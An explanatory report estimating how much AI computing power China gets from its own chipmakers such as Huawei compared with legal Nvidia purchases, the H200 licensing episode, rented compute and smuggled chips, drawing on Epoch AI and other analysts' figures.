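# How much frontier AI capability China gains from imported chips compared with its own

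## What is being compared, and why does compute matter to a rival?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised chips, the most widely used of which come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States government has limited which of these chips companies may sell to China. Chinese firms, above all Huawei, design their own AI chips, but they make fewer of them and the chips are weaker. Chinese AI developers, or labs, therefore use a mixture of domestic chips and foreign ones that they bought legally, got through smugglers or rent in data centres abroad. How much the foreign chips help them depends on how much they add to the labs' compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models.

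### Two worlds

Imagine two versions of China. In one, the labs have domestic chips only, where a domestic chip is one that a Chinese company designed, even if some of its parts came from abroad. In the other, the labs have the same chips and imported compute as well. The gain from imports is whatever separates the two. On a given date it is a difference in capability, meaning how much more the best Chinese model can do in the world with imports. It can also be a difference in time. The lag is the number of months between the leading lab reaching some level of capability and a rival reaching it, so:

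months gained = lag on domestic chips alone − lag with imported compute added

If Chinese labs would trail by 15 months on their own chips and by 9 with imports (both numbers are illustrative), the imports are worth 6 months. Measuring the gain in months is easier than measuring it in capability, which has no natural scale, so a test score of 80 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 40. But the number of months depends on how fast the frontier (the most capable models at the time) is moving. When it moves quickly, the same shortfall in capability equals fewer months.

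Chinese labs have always had Nvidia chips, and even Huawei's hardware has relied on imports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, cites a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, which found processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. How far China would lag on domestic chips alone therefore has to be estimated with a model and cannot be measured.

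Talking about "the same chips" also assumes that China's domestic chips would be no better without imports, and people who disagree about chip sales often disagree about this. If Chinese labs could not buy from Nvidia, they would buy more from Huawei, which might improve faster with the money and feedback. On that view, imports gain China less than they seem to, at least in the long run. The opposing view is that Chinese chipmakers are already going as fast as they can, so imports only make up a shortfall. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a history by the US Congress's research staff, describes both positions. It also notes that in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips, the Chinese government set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030. This is evidence that the controls did not create the drive for self-reliance,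 though they may still have sped it up.

Calling China the "rival" reflects the American point of view. A Chinese lab sees the American companies as its rivals and Nvidia chips as ordinary equipment that has become hard to get. The same question could arise for any country or company trying to catch up, but nearly all the evidence concerns China and the United States. That evidence may not apply to a follower with less engineering talent or no chip industry.

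### What the chips do

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, and using it means repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers together. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally built to draw images for games, suit this work because they do many small multiplications at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the specialised unit that Nvidia added for this work in 2017. In one tick of the chip's clock, it multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps. A modern AI chip has hundreds of such units.

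A processor needs a supply of numbers to work on, and delivering them is often harder than doing the arithmetic. Leading chips keep the numbers in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and connect to it through thousands of tiny wires. Processors have improved much faster than memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at one common kind of arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and speed of their memory took more than three years to double. So a fast chip can spend much of its time waiting for data. HBM is also the part that Chinese chipmakers have the most trouble getting.

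A single chip is far too slow to train a large model. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need about 3,200 years for an illustrative training run of 10²⁶ operations. Thirty thousand of them would need 39 days if every chip ran at its peak the whole time. None does, because chips that share a job have to keep sending each other partial results, and they sit idle until the results arrive. The share of peak speed that a real training run achieves is called utilisation. At a utilisation of one third, the run would take almost four months.

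The links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips themselves. Nvidia sells its current hardware in racks of 72, and Epoch AI reports that each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in its rack but only 100 to chips in other racks. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so engineers work hard to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack. A rival therefore can't do a frontier training run with thirty thousand chips spread among a hundred small buyers. Weaker chips add to the problem because a lab needs more of them for the same work, which means more traffic between chips.

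### Three uses of compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes compute as essential to developing, training and deploying AI systems, and labs divide their compute among roughly those three uses.

Training is the long run that sets the model's parameters, and the compute used in it limits how large the model can be and how much data it can learn from. Labs use research compute to test many ideas at smaller scale before committing tens of thousands of chips to one run. Most of the ideas fail, but those that work account for a large part of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets a lab reach the same capability with less compute. A lab short of research compute can still copy published methods, but it discovers fewer of its own.

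The rest is used to serve users. Every answer takes compute, so the amount needed grows with the number of customers. Reading a user's request is mostly arithmetic, while writing the reply requires repeatedly fetching the model's weights from memory. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has designed for this difference by making one version of the Ascend 950 for reading, with slower memory that is easier to obtain, and putting the scarce HBM in another version that can write.

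Labs can, within limits, move chips between training models and serving customers. A lab that serves its customers on Huawei chips frees its Nvidia chips for training, so the Huawei chips contribute to the training run indirectly. Likewise, using Nvidia chips to serve customers may allow a training run to go ahead on other hardware. The value of imported chips therefore depends on which work the lab would have dropped without them.

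Compute is only one input to AI capability, alongside methods and data, but it is the one a government can most easily withhold. Methods spread through papers, hiring and copying, while chips have to be made and shipped. A follower also has to keep adding compute. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the compute demand of large models doubles every 6 to 10 months. As an illustration that ignores better methods, a lab whose compute stood still for a year at that pace would end it with between a quarter and a little under half of what it needed to keep up with the trend.

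Renting complicates the comparison because a lab can use chips located outside its country. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, Tang and Tran (2026) call cloud access "a path of least resistance" for firms that cannot import the hardware. They expect firms that can own good chips to rent less, and firms that lose access to rented chips to try harder to buy or smuggle them.

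### Counting chips in H100-equivalents

Adding up such different hardware takes a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a chip's peak arithmetic speed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, a model that began shipping in 2022. For a whole stock of chips, the sum is:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100), added up over every type of chip

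An Nvidia H200 counts as about one H100 equivalent (H100e) and a Huawei Ascend 950 as about half, so a lab with 1,000 of each would have about 1,500 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide in recent years add up to more than 15 million H100e, based on peak speed at 8-bit precision, a compact way of storing numbers.

H100e measures performance on paper and doesn't account for memory, the links between chips or software. For example, the two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same H100e because they share the same processor, but one moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from memory and the other moves 4. The H200 and the H100 also have the same H100e, although the H200 has faster memory.

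An H100e count can overstate the usefulness of some chips and understate that of others. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their H100e suggests, because Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. For some work, the count understates the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's, which makes an H20 worth less than a sixth of an H100e. But Nvidia built the H20 for serving users and gave it fast memory, so it is worth a good deal more for that work. An H100e count is a decent measure of how large a stock of chips is, but a poor guide to what a lab can do with it.

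### The controls so far

The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the agency justified the first of them by citing the use of advanced chips in surveillance and for military purposes, including weapons design and battlefield decisions. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader purpose of keeping the American lead in chips and AI and slowing China's development of competitive capabilities.

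The 2022 controls covered Nvidia's two best chips, the A100 and H100, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links between chips, the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used the H800 for its language model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) changed its thresholds to cover those versions, and Nvidia responded by making the H20.

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China as well. MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025) reports that the stated reason was a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later the government reversed itself, and NVIDIA announced that it had assurances of licences (Fortune, 2025). In December 2025 President Trump offered to allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% payment (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for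 Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the export side of that offer into law. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces the agency's most recent step, a rule meant to bring remote access to rented compute into line with the limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the rule's terms.

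| Date | What changed for China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2022 | First chip controls take effect, two weeks after their release on 7 October | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 17 November 2023 | Tighter thresholds, published on 25 October, take effect and catch the A800 and H800 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 9 April 2025 | US government tells Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence, and on 14 April that this will last indefinitely | MLex |
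| 14 July 2025 | Nvidia announces assurances of H20 licences; formal approval follows in August | Fortune; Congressional Research Service |
| 15 January 2026 | Applications to sell the H200 and similar chips move from near-certain refusal to case-by-case review | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2026 | Chips for data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese companies need a licence, wherever the data centre is | Morrison Foerster |

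The January 2026 change was large on paper. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it narrows the performance gap between controlled chips and those open to export from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Sales of American chips to China also depend on the Chinese government, which raised security concerns about the H20 after the United States approved its sale. Tang and Tran cite reports that the Chinese government has since approved some foreign chips only on condition that the buyer also takes domestic ones. They conclude that H200 sales help Chinese labs train frontier models in the short term but do not appear to be weakening China's push to replace American hardware.

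### From chips to safety

Chip shipments affect AI safety through several steps, each of which depends on the one before. The computing a lab does is its number of chips multiplied by their running time and utilisation, so doubling the chips while halving utilisation adds nothing. How much capability the lab gains from that computing depends on how good its methods are. The added capability shortens its lag by some number of months, fewer if the frontier is moving fast. The lag then affects safety through the leader's behaviour, because a leading lab can hold a model back for more testing when its lead is long but may decide it cannot when a competitor is close behind. Whether leading labs would use a longer lead to be more cautious is disputed.

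## How much AI computing power can China produce itself?

A country's output of AI compute is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the speed of each one. China trails on both, and because the two shortfalls multiply, it is much further behind in compute than in chips. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, would produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in the year and Nvidia 5.9 million. In H100e, that is 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. The average Ascend is therefore worth about 0.6 H100e and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9, which gives:

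gap in compute = 3.9 times as many chips × 6.6 times the speed per chip ≈ 26 times

Huawei's output comes to a little under 4% of Nvidia's, and even the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals raise it only to 6%.

Outsiders disagree about how many chips Huawei makes. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) reports that the US Commerce Department put China's 2025 production at 200,000 AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis put Huawei's alone at 805,000 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025). For 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Even if Huawei made twice that many, it would produce less than 8% of Nvidia's compute.

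### Memory decides which chips Huawei can build

Epoch AI reached 1.5 million by estimating how much of each kind of memory Huawei could get in 2026, then determining which chip could use each kind. The H100e column is calculated from the chips' published speeds, which are about 0.5 H100e for an Ascend 950 and 0.76 for the older 910C.

| Chip | Units in 2026 (estimated) | Memory | H100e (estimated) |
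|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, probably not HBM | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM from a stockpile | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Half of the chips are 950PRs, the version for reading users' requests. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote at Huawei's annual conference, Xu (2025) described their memory as a low-cost HBM of Huawei's own design. Epoch AI doubts that it is HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor for HBM, and the chip's bandwidth is closer to that of LPDDR, the cheaper memory common in phones. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing LPDDR in quantity at the start of 2026 but had very little HBM.

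Huawei is still making the 910C, its best chip of 2025, because it has foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) left over. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of it. If 80% went to Huawei, as Epoch AI assumes, that was about 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's chips of late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, including the fifth wasted in packaging failures. The remaining 45 million or so would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. Huawei can't use the old stacks in the 950DT, which needs a faster generation of HBM and 24 gigabytes in each of its four memory positions.

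That leaves the 950DT, Huawei's version for training and for writing replies, with the HBM that CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, can make, plus what smugglers bring in. These are the least certain rows in the table. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, wrote in late November that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its own. Without the 240,000 chips that use Chinese HBM, Huawei's total would be about 14% lower. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate speculative. It derived the figure from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte.

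### How much of a domestic chip is Chinese

Huawei's earlier Ascend chips used foreign silicon for the processor too. A processor contains one or more dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, and a 910C has two. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei in violation of US controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei placed the orders through a shell company, Sophgo. Huawei relied on these dies through 2024 and 2025, while SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was still building up production.

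China imported this memory legally, much of it in a rush before US export controls took full effect. The US government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month, out of 11.4 million in all. With stacks from other suppliers, China had enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

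By 2026 SMIC was making most of Huawei's processors, and memory was the main foreign component. According to Epoch AI's figures, 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year use Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and they supply about two fifths of its compute. The other million use Chinese memory and together provide roughly as much compute as 500,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 2% of Nvidia's output. That is the best available estimate of what Huawei could make in 2026 without foreign memory, but it assumes the factories still use foreign machinery, much of which Chinese firms bought before the export controls.

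Patel and colleagues expected the end of the stockpile to hurt Huawei badly. In September 2025 they forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that without more foreign HBM Huawei would build fewer than a million chips. They dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei used it in the 950PR, which launched on schedule in March, as DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance* (2026) reported. The number of Ascends nearly doubled, but compute grew by only about 60%, to 880,000 H100e from the roughly 550,000 implied by Patel and colleagues' mix for 2025. Much of the increase is in chips that suit only some kinds of work.

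Huawei may return to foreign memory for its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report by The Information that Huawei has told customers the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. Smugglers therefore have packaging firms attach good memory to weak processors that nobody wants, ship the packages to Hong Kong, and melt the memory off in mainland workshops. Many stacks crack or warp along the way. A broker in Shenzhen said that one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, and both Korean firms say they comply with the rules. The broker's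 price, if right, is what we would expect if Chinese factories could not yet meet demand.

### Why each chip is slower

More memory would let Huawei build more chips, but each would still be slow. A chip's speed depends largely on how many transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, fit on it. Factories print transistors with lithography machines, which use light to project a pattern onto silicon. The most advanced machines use light of a much shorter wavelength, so they can draw fine lines in a single exposure. The Dutch firm ASML makes almost all of these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC must instead make fine patterns from several coarser exposures, each slightly shifted. Every extra exposure takes machine time and adds another chance of error.

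SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest chips, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to add about 20% while TSMC moves to a denser generation by 2028, so TSMC's density should remain about twice SMIC's. China is working on its own advanced lithography machines, but Epoch AI does not expect them before 2030.

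Density is only part of the handicap, because older equipment also produces more faulty dies. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reported yields (the share of dies that work) below 50% at SMIC against 90% at TSMC for the same class of process. Defects fall more or less evenly across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to catch one:

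yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI illustrates how yield falls with die size using a phone processor of 137 mm². If 70% of those dies work, the same defect rate leaves 12% working at 800 mm². The same formula gives about 18% for a die of 665 mm², the size in the 910C, and 35% for one of 400 mm², the size in the Ascend 950. With the smaller die, SMIC would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. But the resulting chip is slower, which is why the 950 has a lower H100e than the 910C it succeeds. McGuire reads the drop as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make advanced chips at scale.

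Huawei's Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the peak speed of Nvidia's B300 at 4-bit precision. Nvidia's denser transistors explain some of that gap, and the rest comes from differences in the amount of silicon in each package, power draw and the design of the arithmetic units. Huawei can improve on these by putting larger dies or more dies in each package, but Nvidia is doing the same. Epoch AI expects no Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024, until late 2028.

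### The other Chinese makers

Huawei's domestic competitors include Cambricon, Hygon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba's T-Head. Estimates for these firms are much sparser than for Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, which would put the other firms' combined total at roughly 220,000 H100e in 2026 and the national total at about 1.1 million. That national total is still under 5% of Nvidia's output, and other American companies, including Google and AMD, also design AI chips.

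The smaller firms add less than their growth suggests because they compete with Huawei for the same scarce manufacturing capacity and memory. Cambricon, whose chips are popular at ByteDance, also uses SMIC's factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as its rivals take more. A good design is also not enough without a factory to make it. In 2022 Biren announced the BR100, a chip slightly faster on paper than Nvidia's H100, but Blablová and Rahman report that export restrictions on TSMC's wafers kept it off the market.

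### Forecasts to 2030

In Epoch AI's lowest forecast, Huawei uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and produces the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, while Nvidia produces the equivalent of nearly 100 million. Most of Huawei's memory comes from CXMT, which SemiAnalysis expects to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. XMC supplies an amount equal to 10% of CXMT's output. The forecast assumes that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

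| Forecast | Main assumption | Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | No stockpile, smuggling or slower memory | About 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |
| Epoch AI, heavy smuggling | Ten times the domestic HBM supply smuggled in 2028 | 11% in 2028 |
| Epoch AI, fast memory growth | China's HBM wafer production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030 | In 2030, 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
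| McGuire, median case | 1 million Huawei chips in 2026, 2 million in 2027 | Under 3%, falling to 1% by 2027 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million Huawei chips in 2026, 4 million in 2027 | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |

The heavy-smuggling case is an upper limit. It would take more than $40 billion of smuggled memory, and Epoch AI calls it implausible. The 2030 figure is a rough calculation that depends on a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published. McGuire's cases are forecasts from 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 falls halfway between them. McGuire openly argues for keeping the controls, but his percentages are close to Epoch AI's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both start from the same published Huawei and Nvidia plans.

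In the Chinese-HBM case, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but the gap in computing per gigabyte grows to 9 times, for a total of about 100 times. China's progress in memory should therefore be clear by 2028, though weaker processors will cancel much of it. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which is a better measure than arithmetic for some work, with 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

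The 1% figure is probably too low as a forecast of Huawei's total domestic output. It leaves out chips with slower memory, which in 2026 supply about three times as much compute as chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI excludes them from later years because it sees no sign of them in Huawei's published memory specifications through 2029. But in September 2026, Huawei split the upcoming Ascend 960 into DT and PR versions, as it had done with the 950. If the 960PR, like the 950PR, uses slower, cheap memory, Huawei could make considerably more than 1% of Nvidia's compute, though the extra compute would again suit a narrower range of work.

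### The case for faster growth

Huawei plans to release a new generation of AI chips every year and double the computing power each time. In 2025 Xu promised the 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028. Huawei has since moved the 960 up, to the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT and the third for the 960PR, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). 董's *华为全联接大会* (2026), a Chinese business-news report from the same event, adds a 980 for 2029. Shilov's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports that the 960PR is twice as fast at 4-bit precision as had been expected. That gain would not appear in an H100e count at 8-bit precision, but it matters if more AI work moves to 4-bit arithmetic.

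Huawei's faster design schedule for its Ascend chips does not increase its supply of memory or wafers. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admitted supply could not keep up. Xu had conceded in 2025 that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes for a relatively long time. Huawei's answer is to connect more chips into one system, which can get more out of each chip but doesn't increase the number made. It has shipped more than 1,000 of these "supernodes" to over 370 customers, but it gave no breakdown by size, so their total computing power can't be calculated from that number.

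In the longer run, Huawei plans to rely on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of transistors to fit more into the same area. The stacking needs no advanced lithography, and export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. Huawei reports that its first folded phone processor, in 2026, has 54% more transistors in the same area. AI chips are much harder to fold because they are larger and draw hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and heat is hard to remove from a stack. Stacking also lowers yield because both layers have to work. At the illustrative defect rate above, about half of the stacks of phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1% of the stacks of 800 mm² dies. Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in Ascend chips from 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack denser dies in 2028, so the technique may stop Huawei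 from falling further behind without closing the gap.

The strongest reason to think that China could soon make many more chips comes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that processors were no longer the constraint. They put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and said that with enough HBM, Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. A rough calculation suggests this is plausible. Five million 910Cs need 10 million dies, and a wafer holds about 80 dies of that size. At an illustrative yield of 40%, they would take about 310,000 wafers, or a little over 40% of SMIC's advanced capacity for the year. SMIC would have to take much of that from phone processors, which Patel and colleagues describe as better business.

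They concluded that the HBM controls were working and that the US government should tighten them. A reader who opposes the controls could instead infer from the same numbers that China's dependence on imports would shrink quickly once CXMT mastered HBM. Five million 910Cs would be about 3.8 million H100e, more than four times Huawei's estimated output for 2026 and about a sixth of Nvidia's.

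## How much computing power has China obtained from abroad?

Chinese labs get foreign compute by buying chips legally, buying smuggled chips, and renting chips in data centres abroad. By the end of 2025 they had probably obtained about twice as much compute this way as from China's own chipmakers. Legal sales are fairly easy to count from Nvidia's accounts. Researchers have to estimate smuggling from court cases and interviews with dealers, and cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers.

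### Legal sales up to 2025

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that China has legally bought a little over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. The range is narrow because Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, so nearly all of them were sold there. The A100 was sold worldwide, and most of the uncertainty comes from guessing China's share of those sales.

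| Chip | When China could buy it | Units (estimated) | H100e (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Alongside the A100 and the H20 | 35,500 | 22,000 |

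The H20 makes up three quarters of the chips but just under half of the computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e). Because H100e undercounts the H20's value for serving users, the total probably understates what Chinese firms gained from legal purchases.

### The H200 that mostly did not arrive

Legal sales stopped in April 2025, when the US government blocked the H20. It allowed sales again that summer, but China then restricted purchases. The H200 rule of January 2026 could have restarted sales on a much larger scale.

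The rule applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which makes its TPP about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 has about 2.5 times as much, so the rule covers the H200 but not the B200.

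The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to show that sales to China will not delay American orders, an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and the buyer to screen anyone who uses them remotely. It also caps exports of each model to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States.

CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, turned that last condition into a number. Nvidia had sold an estimated 2 million H200s, and if 85% of them went to American customers, China could buy:

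2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips

AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, raises the total under the cap to nearly 900,000 H100e, about as much as Huawei's entire output for 2026. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 890,000 H200s would raise China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. That implies a projection of less than 360,000 H100e without the H200s. Epoch AI later estimated 880,000 H100e for Huawei alone and about 1.1 million for all Chinese makers. The same chips would have added about 80% to that larger total.

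Chinese demand for H200s was high. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a technology policy think tank, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia restarted the production line and had made about 250,000 more by early March. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It reportedly limited each customer to 75,000 chips, so those ten could have bought at most 750,000.

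The Chinese government kept most H200 chips out because it wants to reduce its dependence on American technology. *Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Chinese customs officials told agents in January that the H200 was "not permitted" to enter, and that the government told technology firms to halt their orders. Nvidia stopped making the chips in March while it waited for approval. Later that month it announced that it would start again because approvals had come through, but these covered only small quantities. In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

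Then the shipments ended. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that it was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Kress did not explain why, or say whether the halt was permanent. Kress gave the sales in dollars only, but a rough conversion is possible. At an assumed price of $27,000 a chip:

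$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 90,000 chips

At $35,000 per chip, the total would be about 70,000 H200s. This is consistent with a separate Reuters report that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, since ten approved buyers with that many each would have 100,000. So China received roughly a tenth of what the American cap allowed.

The stockpile in Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the same assumed price, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the sales Kress reported. Nvidia may not yet have counted the chips as sold, or it may have booked them in another quarter. The 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous people and may also be too high. If it is right, China could substantially increase its supply of compute within weeks by changing its mind, without Washington approving more sales.

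### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute then in the country. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would account for most of that compute.

The estimate combines two methods. For the first, Epoch AI added up the diversions from the legal supply chain that prosecutors or journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up about nine tenths of that compute. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000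 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100e.

Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore reduces the total, assuming that about 80% of what has been reported is accurate and applying further discounts to individual cases. It then scales the result up for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter is detected. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate affects the estimate more than any other input. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible, and the same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%. It chose a quarter partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators have estimates of how much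 they miss, but no one knows whether chip smuggling resembles either.

The other method estimates the total from dealers' sales inside China. Selling controlled chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can count them. A 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips. The owner of one shop described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells per year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

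Epoch AI combines the two methods by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the court cases. Averaging narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges, which is why the lower end of 290,000 is higher than that of either method alone. Anyone who distrusts this averaging would do better with a range of about 200,000 to 2 million.

Other researchers have produced lower medians, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's.

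| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

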